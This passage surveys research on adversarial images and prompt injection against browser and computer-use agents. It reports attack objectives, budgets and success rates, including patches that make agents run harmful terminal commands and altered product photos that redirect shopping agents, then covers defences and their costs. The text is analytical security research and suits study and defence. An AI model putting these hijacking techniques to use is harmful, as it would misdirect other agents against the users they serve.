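The user gives the agent a task in ordinary words, such as finding a particular product and putting it in the shopping cart. The agent then repeats four steps, which Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, describe for agents that use a web browser:

1. The agent's software takes a screenshot and lists the controls available for the next action, each with a label such as a number.
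2. A vision-language model receives the task, the screenshot and the list, usually with a record of earlier actions. It answers in free text, for example that the next action is to click item 21 because it matches the product.
3. The software extracts the command from this answer and discards the explanation.
4. The software looks up which control is number 21 and clicks it. The page changes, and the loop begins again with a new screenshot.

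Some agents get the list of controls from the page's code or from accessibility data, the description of buttons and fields that browsers provide for screen readers. Others use a screen parser, a program that finds the controls in the screenshot, draws numbered boxes around them and describes each one in text. *SnapGuard* (2026) concerns agents that work from the screenshot alone. Such an agent may have to give a position on the screen instead of choosing a numbered control.

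Page code gives the agent a second source of information besides the screenshot. If a seller makes a black phone look white to the model, the product's title still contains the word "black". But the code often doesn't describe what a photograph shows, so the model still needs the screenshot to tell similar products apart. An attacker can also put misleading text in the code.

### Written instructions, pop-ups and optimised pixels

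The simplest way to misdirect an agent is to put an instruction in text it will read, such as a forum post. This is called prompt injection, and it works because language models tend to follow instructions wherever they appear in the input. Another method is to show the agent something misleading, such as a pop-up window that it clicks but a person would probably close. Neither method requires access to the model, but a person or a text filter may notice the message.

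An optimised picture uses pixel changes, rather than a readable message, to push the model towards a chosen output. The attack is harder to notice, but the attacker needs either the model's weights or another model on which to make changes that will transfer to the target.

### A product photograph with a false caption

Wu, Koh and colleagues tested what a dishonest seller could do by altering one product photograph (*Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Agents*, June 2024). They used VisualWebArena, a test environment with a classified-advertising site, a shop and a forum. The seller could not alter the rest of the page and could change each pixel value by at most 16 of 256 levels.

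The agents in the main test received a screenshot with numbered marks and a text list of the marked items. A web page can contain many small pictures that are hard to make out in a screenshot, so a small open model, LLaVA, captioned each one, and the software added the captions to the list. On the selected tasks, an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4V completed 82% with captions and 60% without them.

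The captions also gave the attacker a way in. Let x be the photograph, d the alteration and z a false caption. The attacker looks for the permitted d that maximises

log p(z | x + d)

where p is the probability that LLaVA assigns to the caption. The search uses PGD and needs full access to LLaVA, but none to the main model. Some false captions misdescribed the product or its price. Others contained orders, such as telling the user that the product was no longer available. A person looking at the photograph sees no message, but the captioning model writes one, and the main model reads it alongside the user's task. The attack therefore starts with optimised pixels and ends as prompt injection.

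Wu and colleagues also tried a transfer attack that doesn't rely on LLaVA. They altered the photograph so that several public CLIP encoders would match it to a false description instead of the true one. They tested the attack on agents without captions and on agents whose main model wrote its own captions.

The table gives the share of attempts in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. "False belief" means the agent acted on a wrong idea of what was on the page, and "different goal" means it pursued a task the user had not set.

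| Main model | False belief, LLaVA captions | Different goal, LLaVA captions | False belief by transfer, no captions | False belief by transfer, model's own captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 75% | 57% | 21% | 43% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56% | 28% | 12% | 32% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 58% | 45% | 18% | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 48% | 11% | 18% | 34% |

These figures come from the first version of the study, which the researchers later expanded and retitled *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*.

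The high rates in the first two columns don't mean that the commercial models misread the photograph. When the researchers showed GPT-4V the altered pictures directly, it described 95% of them accurately and never produced the false caption. In the agent, however, it relied on the false caption instead of the picture. When the main models wrote their own captions, the attack on LLaVA succeeded only 5% to 6% of the time. Wu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's low rate for different goals may reflect training to prioritize some sources of instructions over others.

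The transfer attack did change how the main models described images, though less often. It relied on using several encoders at once, as in the 2016 attack on Clarifai. Among pictures altered to make a model misreport a visible feature such as colour, GPT-4V gave the intended false description for 71% of those made with four encoders and 9% to 31% of those made with one.

The rest of the screen made the transfer attack harder. In a separate test, the researchers placed an altered picture and three ordinary ones on a blank background. The attack succeeded 55% of the time when the altered picture was half as wide as the screenshot and no text described it. The rate was 13% when the picture was one-sixteenth as wide and text revealed its real content. Text about a product therefore offers some protection, but not when an attacked captioning model writes it.

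Two choices in the test design raise the success rates. The best agent could complete only 17% of VisualWebArena's tasks, so the researchers built their 200 attack tasks from those. They also started the agent on the page with the altered photograph, which an agent in real use might never have reached. When Han and colleagues later repeated the attack on other agents and counted only actions that the browser carried out, its average success rate was at most 17.4%.

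### Patches that dictate a command

In March 2025, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, in *MIP against Agent*, tried to control the main model directly with altered pictures they call malicious image patches. A patch is meant to make the model write out a complete set of harmful commands, which the agent's software would then run. One of the two sets would fill the computer's memory with useless data, and the other would open a pornographic website.

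The agents ran in Windows Agent Arena, a test environment for agents that operate a Windows computer. They used open models from Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision series, and the attacker had full access to the weights. The patch was either the centre of a desktop background or the picture in a post on the social network Bluesky. It covered about one-seventh of the screen on the desktop and about one-ninth in the post. The perturbation budget was 25/255, but the desktop patch faded towards its corners, so its pixels changed much less on average.

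An attempt counted as successful only if the model's text matched the intended commands exactly. The researchers tested the model both when it always picked the most likely next token and when it sampled tokens at random according to its own probabilities. The ranges cover both locations and both sets of commands, except in the last two rows, which cover only the desktop patch that filled the memory.

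| Patch made for | Tested on | Likeliest token | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task and one screen | The same task and screen | 100% | 100% |
| One task and one screen | 12 new tasks, same screen | 57% to 100% | 31% to 66% |
| One task and one screen | Same task, 12 new screens | 0% | 0% |
| 12 tasks and 12 screens | New tasks and new screens | 100% | 75% to 90% |
| 12 tasks and 12 screens | New tasks, new screens and a different screen parser | 40% to 98% | 24% to 71% |
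| 12 tasks, 12 screens and three models | New tasks and new screens, same three models | 100% | 93% to 96% |
| 12 tasks, 12 screens and three models | A fourth model | 0% | 0% |

A patch made for one screen failed on every other screen. Training it on twelve screens made it work on new ones, much as a universal perturbation works on many pictures, but took at least 20,000 optimisation steps, compared with 600 to 3,000 for a single screen. But the new screens did not vary much. On the desktop, only the icons moved, and never over the patch. On Bluesky, the altered post always came first in the feed and only the posts after it changed. The results don't show what happens when a user scrolls the patch halfway off the screen or opens the site in a smaller window.

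The patch never worked on the fourth model, and this failure is more informative. The three models in the search included the 90-billion-weight Llama model trained to follow instructions, and the fourth was the version without that training. Aichberger and colleagues note that this agrees with Schaeffer's tests, in which image jailbreaks rarely transferred even between similar models.

An agent normally sees a picture partway through a task, when its input already includes a record of earlier steps. To test this, the researchers asked the agent to summarise the latest posts on Bluesky, let it navigate to the site, and then gave the model screenshots of the site with patches added. With the predictable setting, the patches succeeded on new screens 42% to 67% of the time, depending on the commands, compared with 100% at the start of a task. Earlier steps can therefore interfere with the attack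 even when the patch stays the same.

### Control over the whole page

In *WebInject*, Wang, Bloch and colleagues (2025) gave the attacker control of much more of the screen. They assumed that the attacker runs or has broken into a website, can change the page's code and every visible pixel, and knows the agent's model. The study appeared in May 2025 as *EnvInjection*, and a language-processing conference published it that November. The figures below come from the *EnvInjection* version.

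The researchers used 212 real web pages and 500 generated ones, and tested five open models with 11 billion weights or fewer. They usually tried to make the agent click at a randomly chosen position. With alterations limited to 16/255, the attack succeeded 96% to 98% of the time, depending on the model. They fitted each alteration to one page, one user request and one action, but it usually still worked when the user reworded the request. On one set of pages, rewording lowered the success rate from 98.8% to 95.7%.

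For comparison, the researchers placed pop-ups with written instructions on the same pages. They tried four phrasings, and the best one for each model got the agent to click the pop-up 6% to 35% of the time. The researchers optimised the pixels against each model's own gradients but did not tune the written instructions in the same way, so the comparison favours the pixels and doesn't show that written instructions generally work less well.

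Control over the page is a strong assumption. Someone who has it can already change what a link does, move a button or redirect the visitor without using an adversarial perturbation. An optimised perturbation is useful mainly if the attacker wants the page to look and work normally for people while agents do something else, such as clicking on pay-per-click advertisements. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker may not be able to change the code of highly trusted sites such as Amazon. On those sites, an attacker is more likely to control only a single picture, as Wu's seller does.

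They also did not test whether people noticed the changes, relying instead on a convention from earlier research that budgets up to 16/255 are hard to see. Web pages often have large areas of plain white, where faint noise may be easier to notice than in a photograph.

### What a screen adds to the problem

An attacker who submits a picture to an image service knows roughly what the model will receive. When an agent views the picture on a screen, the file goes through several steps before it reaches the model, and each step can stop the attacker's alteration from working.

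Computers adjust colours to suit the monitor, so the pixel values in a screenshot differ from those in the web page. Wang and colleagues first optimised a perturbation for the screenshot and added it to the page's own pixels, but it failed every time on all five models. The attack worked only after they trained a small network to imitate the colour conversion and included that network in the optimisation. Monitors also differ in size, so a perturbation meant for several of them has to fit within the area that all of them display.

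The agent's software then resizes the screenshot to fit the model. The usual resizing programs don't provide a gradient, so during the search Wang's and Aichberger's groups replaced them with a similar calculation that does. Wu's transfer attack worked better when the researchers prepared the alteration at a low resolution, probably because this left fewer ways to exploit the quirks of particular encoders. Displaying the finished image at other resolutions then made little difference.

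A screen parser can also interfere with the attack by drawing one of its numbered boxes across the patch, which covers some of the altered pixels. Aichberger and colleagues placed the patch outside the parser's boxes and checked during the search that the alteration did not cause new ones. The model also processes the rest of the screen, so content the attacker doesn't control can weaken the attack. In the page-based ad blocker, processing the whole page let one user's picture hide another user's post.

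Finally, the output has to be a valid action. A moderator fails if its score falls below a threshold, whereas an agent's software needs a command it can carry out. For commands y made up of n tokens, the probability that the model writes them exactly is

p(y) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × … × p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

where each probability also depends on the screenshot and the rest of the input. Aichberger and colleagues stopped their search once every token had a probability above 99%. If each were exactly 99%, the model would write their 33-token commands correctly 0.99³³ ≈ 72% of the time under random sampling, and their 52-token commands only 0.99⁵² ≈ 59% of the time. With the predictable setting it would get both right every time, because each correct token would still be the likeliest. This helps explain why random sampling lowered many of the success rates, although the measured rates on the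 training screens were higher than these minimums.

Wu's attack avoids this problem because the main model writes the command. The attacker only has to mislead the model about a product, and the model identifies that product as item 3 on one page and item 7 on another. According to Aichberger's group, such indirect attacks can still fail because a misled agent may be unable to work out the harmful action.

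### Commercial agents

None of these results gives an attack success rate for an agent sold to the public. Wu and colleagues used leading commercial models of 2024, but in an agent they had built themselves. Their highest rates depended on an open captioning model that the attacker could inspect, and they give no evidence that commercial agents used one. Without captions, the transfer attack succeeded 12% to 21% of the time.

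The attacks that nearly always succeeded needed the main model's weights, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not publish for the models behind their agents. Wang and colleagues lacked the computing power to test transfer to closed models. Aichberger and colleagues found no transfer even to another model from the same series. They argue that patches could still be a serious threat, because a success rate of one in a million would compromise hundreds of systems if agents became as popular as chatbots. But their results suggest that a patch would work often on agents that use a model it was made for and hardly ever on others, so the danger depends on how many people run those models and come across the patch.

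The researchers also describe how a hijacked agent could repost the patch and spread it to other agents, but they did not test this. These studies also did not test protections a company might add around its model, such as asking the user to confirm a purchase.

Written instructions had already worked against a commercial agent by then, so an attacker who could use them had little reason to compute an image patch. Aichberger and colleagues cite a 2024 demonstration in which the security researcher Johann Rehberger took over Anthropic's Claude Computer Use with prompt injection.

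Wu's transfer attack needed less knowledge of its target than the other image attacks in these studies, but its success rates were mostly lower. It also most closely resembles the 2026 attacks on commercial models, which also relied on public encoders.

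## From a misread screenshot to an executed action, 2026

Aichberger's group counted a malicious patch as successful once the model had written out the intended commands. But the agent's software still has to turn that text into an action, and the action has to do what the attacker wants. In 2026, researchers measured more closely how many attacks get through these later steps.

An attack that uses an altered photograph to change a shopping agent's click works only if the model's answer is in a format that the software accepts, names the control the attacker intended, and arrives when the browser can carry it out. Suppose the agent should click item 3. If the photograph makes the model give a confused description of the page, the software finds no command and does nothing. If the model answers "click item 7" on a page with six items, there is nothing to click. If the page has changed since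 the attacker prepared the photograph, item 7 may be another seller's product.

### Disturbing an answer and choosing one

Many attacks fail even earlier, because they change the answer without inserting the attacker's words. Liu and Lao (2026) measured these two effects separately in *VisInject*. They tried to insert seven phrases, including a web address and an advertising slogan, into four small open models' answers to ordinary questions about a picture. For each phrase, they searched for images that produced it however the user worded the question. They then used a published noise generator to convert these images into faint patterns, which they added to seven photographs and screenshots with a budget of 16/255.

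Researchers compared 6,615 answers about altered pictures with the answers about the originals. The answers differed clearly in 66.4% of the pairs according to an automatic text comparison, and substantially in 46.6% as judged by a language model. But only 50 answers (0.756%) contained any trace of the attacker's phrase or its subject, and two (0.030%) contained the phrase itself.

The 66.4% is an average of two extremes. Three of the models gave a clearly different answer at least 98.6% of the time, while the fourth, BLIP-2, never did in 2,205 attempts. BLIP-2 compresses each picture into 32 tokens before its language model receives it. This compression may remove the faint pattern, but Liu and Lao did not test that explanation against others.

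They put the gap between disturbing an answer and controlling it at about 90-fold, which fits the text comparison, but the judge's figure gives about 62-fold. They also write that they checked the judge against a human labeller, but this labeller was another language model, Claude Opus 4.7.

Both answers that contained the full phrase were about a screenshot of program code. When the researchers asked for all the text in the screenshot, the model included the attacker's web address. In other cases, the model wrote something related, such as "account number" when the target phrase contained "card number". The attack seems to work best when similar text would already fit the picture.

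The rate is low for this attack but can be higher for others. Liu and Lao suspect that the noise generator erased most of the exact wording. Aichberger's team optimised their patches directly for the intended text, and the patches produced it almost every time on the models they were made for. Still, disturbing a moderator's answer may be enough to evade it, while disturbing an agent may only make it fail at its task.

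### From written text to a changed computer

In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) traced an attack from the model's answer, through the parser, to the computer's final state. The parser is the part of the agent's software that extracts a command from the answer. The attacker controls one picture of 700 by 500 pixels on a web page that the agent visits while working for the user. The altered picture is meant to make the agent open a terminal, a window for typed commands, and enter a harmful one. The researchers combined 15 harmful effects, such as copying a private key, changing a settings file or stopping a network service, with two web pages and four harmless user tasks. They ran each of the 120 combinations once on each of five open models, for a total of 600 cases.

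They measured success at three stages. At the text stage, the model's answer had to contain the complete target text. At the action stage, the parser had to recognise the intended action. At the final stage, a check of the computer had to find the harmful change.

| Model | Text | Action | Final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
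| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| All 600 cases | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

The attacks failed differently on each model. Aguvis often wrote explanations or an incomplete command, which the parser rejected. EvoCUA kept inspecting the page instead of acting, and the two Qwen models sometimes returned to the user's task. UI-TARS clicked in the wrong place or repeated the same action. Some attacks produced output that the parser accepted but still failed, for example because the agent typed into the wrong window or carried out the steps in the wrong order.

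The text rate can be misleading on its own. With UI-TARS, the patch always produced the target text but never changed the computer. The overall rate also depends heavily on the choice of models. Qwen3.5-4B accounts for 67 of the 122 complete successes. Against the other four models together, the attack succeeded completely in 55 of 480 cases, or 11.5%.

The parser may not account for the whole gap of 225 between the 507 successful answers and the executed actions, because *AgentHijack* is inconsistent about where the 507 comes from. Its method section calls the text rate an offline measurement, made before the patch goes onto a live page, but its results table and appendix list the rate among the online results. The offline reading better fits the discussion of failures, where Liu and colleagues describe cases that produced the target text offline but only a stray click or another unrelated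 action online. If the rate was measured offline, the drop from 84.5% to 47.0% combines the parser's rejections with the damage done when a browser displays the patch and the agent captures the screen, and the figures don't show how much each contributed.

The patch also depended on its exact position. In one test, it produced the target text in 11 of 12 attempts at the position used for the optimisation. When the researchers moved it to eight nearby positions, it failed in all 96 attempts. An attacker would therefore need to know how the page will appear on the victim's screen. Random patches did not reliably produce the text, so the effect came from the optimised pattern and not merely from the presence of an unusual picture on the page.

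Other choices made success easier. The perturbation budget was about 32/255, twice that of many other agent studies, and the test pages used the same layouts as the pages used for optimisation. All four user tasks already required the agent to open a terminal, so the harmful command was closer to its normal work than it would be for an agent that only reads web pages. For goals that involved stealing information, the final check looked for a copy on the same computer, so a success doesn't mean the attacker received anything.

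In one successful attack, the agent opened the terminal, copied a file to a folder chosen by the attacker, and then went back to installing the program the user had asked for. A user who checked only whether the program was installed could miss the attack.

### One product photograph in many layouts

Han and colleagues chose a goal much closer to the agent's ordinary work. In their attack, WebMirage, a seller alters one product photograph so that a shopping agent clicks that product instead of the one it would have picked. The seller can't change the rest of the page and doesn't know which other products will appear, where on the page the photograph will be, or what number the agent's software will give it.

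The changing number is a particular problem, because an alteration that always produces "click 3" fails wherever the product has another number. Han and colleagues therefore rebuilt the page repeatedly during the search, with different neighbours and the photograph in different places. In outline, they looked for the permitted alteration d that minimises

the average, over k and z, of L(S(x + d, k, z), cₖ)

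Here x is the photograph, k is its place on the page, and z is the set of neighbouring pictures. S is the resulting screenshot, and cₖ is the command to click the number assigned to the product in place k. The loss L is low when the model is likely to write that command. The formula extends expectation over transformation to the arrangement of the page, and the target command changes with the arrangement.

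An agent's software usually discards the model's explanation, so the researchers also examined the code to find which words of the answer affect the click, and targeted only those. This shortened the target from an average of 88 tokens to 9.5 and raised the average success rate from 70.4% to 91.9%. Even without this step, the rate was far above that of earlier attacks, which suggests that most of the improvement came from matching the command to each layout.

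The tests covered 1,710 tasks on 13 public websites, including Amazon and Airbnb, and 540 in VisualWebArena, for a total of 2,250. The researchers used four agent configurations and six open models, and limited the alteration of the one photograph to 16/255. An attempt counted as a success only if the browser clicked the attacker's product. Success rates for the four configurations ranged from 85.4% to 96.2% and averaged 91.9%.

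The strongest earlier method in the comparison, Chameleon (not the image-scaling attack of the same name), averaged 17.4%. It was designed to make the agent open a fixed web address, which doesn't depend on the page layout. Han and colleagues changed the goal to clicking a fixed item number, which is wrong as soon as the product moves. The 17.4% is therefore good evidence that fixed answers work badly on changing pages, but weaker evidence of how well Chameleon achieves its original goal.

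The comparison with written instructions also favours the photograph, because the researchers tuned the photograph to each model but did not tune the written instruction, which they had adapted from an attack on web forms. That instruction, placed in the product's text, succeeded 4.8% to 9.6% of the time.

### How far the 91.9% extends

The average covers only tasks that the agent had completed without the attack, choosing a product other than the attacker's. This is a sensible way to isolate the attack's effect, but it excludes tasks the agent would have failed anyway. The user requests were new, but the researchers had already used the page layouts in the search. On new layouts, one of the agents, SeeAct, clicked the attacker's product 1.6 to 8.1 percentage points less often, depending on the model and the type of website.

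Further tests changed one or two conditions at a time. Most of the rates below are averages over five models, and the first three come from shopping pages with four matching products.

| Test | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Position fixed, three unfamiliar neighbours instead of one | 91.4%, down from 97.4% |
| Neighbours fixed, three changes of position instead of none | 85.6%, down from 96.8% |
| Changed neighbours and three changes of position | 80.0% |
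| User's request reworded | 89.8%, down from 94.1% |
| Budget of 8/255 instead of 16/255 | 73.2%, down from 93.8% |
| Photograph fills 2% of the screenshot instead of 10% | 62.8%, down from 97.4% |
| Photograph made for a closely related model | 81.2% to 93.5% |
| Photograph made for a model from another family | 4.5% to 23.8% |

WebMirage tolerated changes in the page much better than the *AgentHijack* patch, which failed whenever it moved. This was as expected, because Han's group included different positions in its search and Liu's group trained for only one. Picture size mattered more than most changes to the page. Success was also lowest on the home-services website, at 69.0% to 80.1%. Thumbnails there were often smaller, and requests often concerned qualities that a photograph can't show, such as a babysitter's experience.

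On other model families, the attack again influenced the agent's answer without controlling it. The altered photograph made the attacker's command more probable in every test, but the agent still rarely clicked the product.

Han and colleagues also ran SeeAct from the user's first request to the end of the task. It clicked the attacker's product in 90.0% of cases, and in 86.9% it also completed the purchase, booking or choice of provider. Logins, pop-ups and pages that did not load caused most of the later failures. The agent turned away from the attacker's product in only 9.4% of those failures, so the later steps offered little protection after it had made the wrong choice.

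On the public websites, the researchers swapped the photograph inside their own browser to avoid exposing real customers. This also bypassed any processing a shopping site applies to uploaded pictures. In a separate test, JPEG compression alone reduced the success rate to 75.2%, so a real seller would probably succeed somewhat less often than the main result suggests.

### Agents that point at a position

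WebMirage applies only to agents that choose from a list of items. Other agents give a position on the screen. In *MissClick*, Ran and Zhao (2026) studied two open models that do this, OS-Atlas and UGround. Both write coordinates digit by digit on a scale from 0 to 1,000, so changing the hundreds digit by one moves the click by 100 units, but changing the last digit by one moves it by only one unit. An attack that weights every digit equally therefore puts much of its effort into changes that hardly move the click.

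To push the click away from the correct control, Ran and Zhao worked with the average value of each digit. If the model gives digit v the probability p(v), the average is

Σ v × p(v), summed over v = 0 to 9

Multiplying the averages by 100, 10 and 1 and adding the results gives an expected coordinate, which the search can move with gradients. This doesn't work as well when the attacker wants a particular position. Suppose the hundreds digit should be 5, but the model assigns a probability of 0.48 to the digit 1, 0.16 to 8 and 0.36 to 9. The average is 5, but the model will write 1 because it is the most likely digit. To target a particular position, the researchers instead raised the probability of each required digit directly and gave more weight to higher place values.

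The attack made OS-Atlas miss the correct control in 75.07% of 1,272 tasks and UGround in 72.93%. It made them click a control of the attacker's choice in 44.86% and 62.67% of 896 tasks, respectively. The miss rates include answers with no usable coordinates, which would stop an agent rather than misdirect it.

The attacker in this study has full access to the model and can alter the whole screenshot, a much stronger position than that of a seller with one photograph. The tests used single screenshots, so they don't show what an agent would do after a misplaced click.

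### Why 20.3% and 91.9% are compatible

*AgentHijack* and WebMirage differ in almost everything that goes into their success rates.

| | *AgentHijack* | WebMirage |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Run a harmful command in a terminal | Click the attacker's product instead of another |
| Attacker's picture | Always in the same place | Appears in different places |
| Perturbation budget | About 32/255 | 16/255 |
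| Access while preparing the picture | Full access to the target model | Full access to the target model |
| Cases counted | All 600 | Only tasks completed without the attack, with a different choice |
| Success | The computer's final state has changed | The browser has clicked the product |
| Success rate | 20.3% | 91.9% |

The difference in the attackers' goals probably explains much of the gap. A shopping agent has to click some product, and WebMirage only changes which one. The model can already format the command correctly, and the remaining steps lead to a purchase as usual. In *AgentHijack*, the agent has to write a long, exact command unrelated to the user's request and enter it in the right window. Each requirement gives the attack another way to fail.

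The losses after the first wrong action fit this explanation. WebMirage's rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points between the click and the completed task, whereas *AgentHijack*'s rate fell by 26.7 points between the action stage and the final state. The studies used different models and agents, so it's unclear how much of the difference is due to the goal. The comparison does show that neither study's rate is a general success rate for image attacks on agents.

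### What follows for closed agents

Both groups optimised their pictures on the models they attacked, except in WebMirage's transfer tests, which used pictures optimised on a different open model. An outsider can't optimise pictures directly on an agent's model if the developer keeps its weights secret. For such an agent, WebMirage's success rate of 4.5% to 23.8% across model families is a better guide than 91.9%, but still a rough one, because the transfer tests used older open models and the pictures were optimised on one model at a time. An attacker might do better by optimising on several at once, as in the attacks that made commercial models misrecognise pictures.

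Secrecy protects less if a company builds its agent on an open model. WebMirage still succeeded at least 81.2% of the time on related models, including fine-tuned variants. An attacker who guessed which open model a product was derived from could prepare a picture on that model, and it might work on the product if the company had not changed the model much. Han and colleagues did not test this on a commercial product.

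Instead of dictating a command, an attacker can also make the model mistake one product for another, as Wu and colleagues did with commercial models in 2024. Such attacks have since become easier to transfer between models, but even if a model often misdescribes products, a wrong purchase happens only when the agent chooses the wrong product and the browser carries out that choice.

Readable content remains an easier way to mislead agents. *MIRAGE* (2026), which is unrelated to WebMirage, placed realistic misleading content in screenshots from ten mobile apps. All five agents tested were vulnerable, including one that used OpenAI's closed model GPT-4o mini. More realistic content did not succeed more often. Each test covered one action on one screenshot, so the study measured wrong decisions, not the results of complete tasks.

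### What developers' own tests measure

AI companies publish some test results for agents in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 divides its prompt injection tests into coding, computer use and browser use, and also covers outside testers and a live bounty programme. Results can differ greatly between tasks. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical screen without added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate reached 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

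If the attempts had been independent, a 17.8% chance each time would have made at least one success in 200 almost certain. The lower figure suggests that attacks failed every time in some test cases and succeeded quickly in others. It also shows why success rates should be reported with the number of attempts. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment and reported a 1.4% success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. That figure is the share of all attacks that succeeded, so the chance that a persistent attacker eventually succeeds could be higher.

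Newer models did better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If the scenarios were independent and typical, that result is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives an average of 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol when the instructions were in material the agent processed.

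These rates are for prompt injection, and the accompanying examples are written instructions, either hidden on a web page or placed in an email, a file or a tool's response. A model can learn to give such instructions less authority than the user's request. That training doesn't directly address a photograph that contains no instruction and only makes one product look like a better match. The low rates therefore don't measure how well the same agents resist optimised pixels.

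The same caution applies to GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI describes it as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol to jailbreaks, including over longer runs. Jailbreaks try to make a model break its rules, so this doesn't show how well Astra resists pictures altered to make it misread them. In transfer tests, altered pictures did make Astra recognise the wrong content, but the tests ended once it had described the picture, so they don't measure how often it would click the wrong thing.

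## Defences and what they cost, 2018 to 2026

Training an agent to ignore instructions on a web page doesn't stop it from misreading a photograph. To reduce such errors, developers can use adversarial training. They repeatedly alter the training pictures to mislead the current model, then adjust the model to classify the altered pictures correctly.

*AdaGAT* (2025) describes this as min-max optimisation. For each picture x with correct label y, an attack searches for the worst permitted alteration d. Training then looks for the weights w that minimise

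the average, over all (x, y), of the maximum of L(w, x + d, y) over every permitted d

where L is the loss. The inner search is usually PGD with a few steps. Ten steps need ten gradient calculations before the one that updates the weights, so training takes roughly eleven times as much computation.

### What robustness costs in accuracy

The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks image classifiers by their accuracy on pictures altered by a standard set of attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the 186 models on the leaderboard with ordinary models. The table shows the most robust model in each test and how much accuracy robust models lost on average on unaltered pictures, compared with ordinary models of exactly the same design.

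| Pictures | Permitted change | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, altered | Average loss against the same design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | 93.6% | 75.28% | 7.92 points |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean length 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 4.04 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 8/255 per value | 75.13% | 44.78% | 13.96 points |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 4/255 per value | 78.80% | 62.12% | 8.52 points |

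The best robust ImageNet model still gave the right answer for about 79% of the pictures it had classified correctly before the attack (62.12 / 78.80). This is real progress, since ordinary classifiers usually get almost none right under such attacks. But the robust model classified only 78.80% of unaltered pictures correctly, 12.2 points less than the best ordinary model's 91.00%. A platform that adopted it would make more mistakes every day in return for protection against attacks it may seldom face.

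The drop in score varies by model, and one robust ImageNet model scored 0.39 points higher than its ordinary counterpart. However, Bunzel took the ordinary ImageNet scores from older training recipes, so the comparison may understate how much robustness lowers scores. Bunzel also had exact matches for only 90 of the 186 models.

Ilyas and colleagues' work on faint but predictive patterns suggests why adversarial training lowers accuracy. The training makes a model rely less on patterns that an attacker can reverse, including some that help it classify ordinary photographs.

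The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so better ones may exist. The scores cover only classifiers with fixed lists of labels, not the vision-language models that run agents. The ImageNet limit on pixel changes, 4/255, is a quarter of the limit in WebMirage, which used an altered product photograph to redirect shopping agents.

### What a proof can guarantee

When an attack fails, a stronger one might still succeed. Certified robustness rules this out with a proof that no alteration within a stated limit can change the model's answer for a given picture.

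If each input to a linear detector can change by at most e, the score can fall by at most e times the sum of the weights' absolute values. In the earlier example of a detector with 519,168 inputs, a limit of 2/255 allowed a fall of about 4.07. A picture with a score of +5 therefore provably stays above zero under any change within that limit, but a picture with a score of +2 has no such guarantee.

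Deep networks are harder to certify because the developer has to bound the effect of an alteration through every layer, and the bounds usually become looser along the way. Randomised smoothing avoids this by classifying many noisy copies of the picture and taking the most common answer. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ and the most common answer has a probability of at least p, where p is above one half. Then no alteration with a Euclidean length below

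R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is about 0.58. In practice, the developer estimates p from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

A radius of 0.58 is small for a photograph. Altering every value of a 224-by-224 colour picture by 4/255 produces a change of length 6.09, more than ten times the radius. If the attacker spreads the change evenly, the proof covers less than half a brightness step per value.

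The guarantee also covers only the kind of alteration named in the proof, so a certificate for small pixel changes does not apply to a rotated picture or a sticker. A model can be certifiably stable and still give the wrong answer. RobustBench lists some models with proofs but mainly measures performance under actual attacks.

### Why a defence needs an attack of its own

In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses knowledge of the defence to try to get past it. A test that doesn't include an adaptive attack may show only that an old attack no longer works.

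Suppose a program rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classifying the picture. A tiny change usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero. The defence then appears to work because ordinary PGD has no gradient to follow. But rounding can double an attacker's change. For example, raising a value from 119 to 127 changes the rounded value from 112 to 128. An attacker who knows about the rounding can replace it during the search with a smooth approximation that has a useful gradient.

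Several published defences failed in this way because they hid the gradient without removing the adversarial examples. Random changes to the input can also make a simple test misleading, because each gradient reflects only one random version. An adaptive attacker averages the gradient over many versions, a method called expectation over transformation. If the defence adds a detector, the attacker can search for an image that both misleads the model and passes the detector.

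The RobustBench leaderboard uses AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each model. The paper *RobustBench* cites a large study in which AutoAttack lowered almost all the originally published robustness figures. But developers could design defences around AutoAttack, so the leaderboard's maintainers also invite attacks tailored to individual models.

This standard matters most where attackers can study the defence for as long as they like, as they can with an ad blocker. Percival's replacement network was never tested this way.

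### Training moderators on disguised pictures

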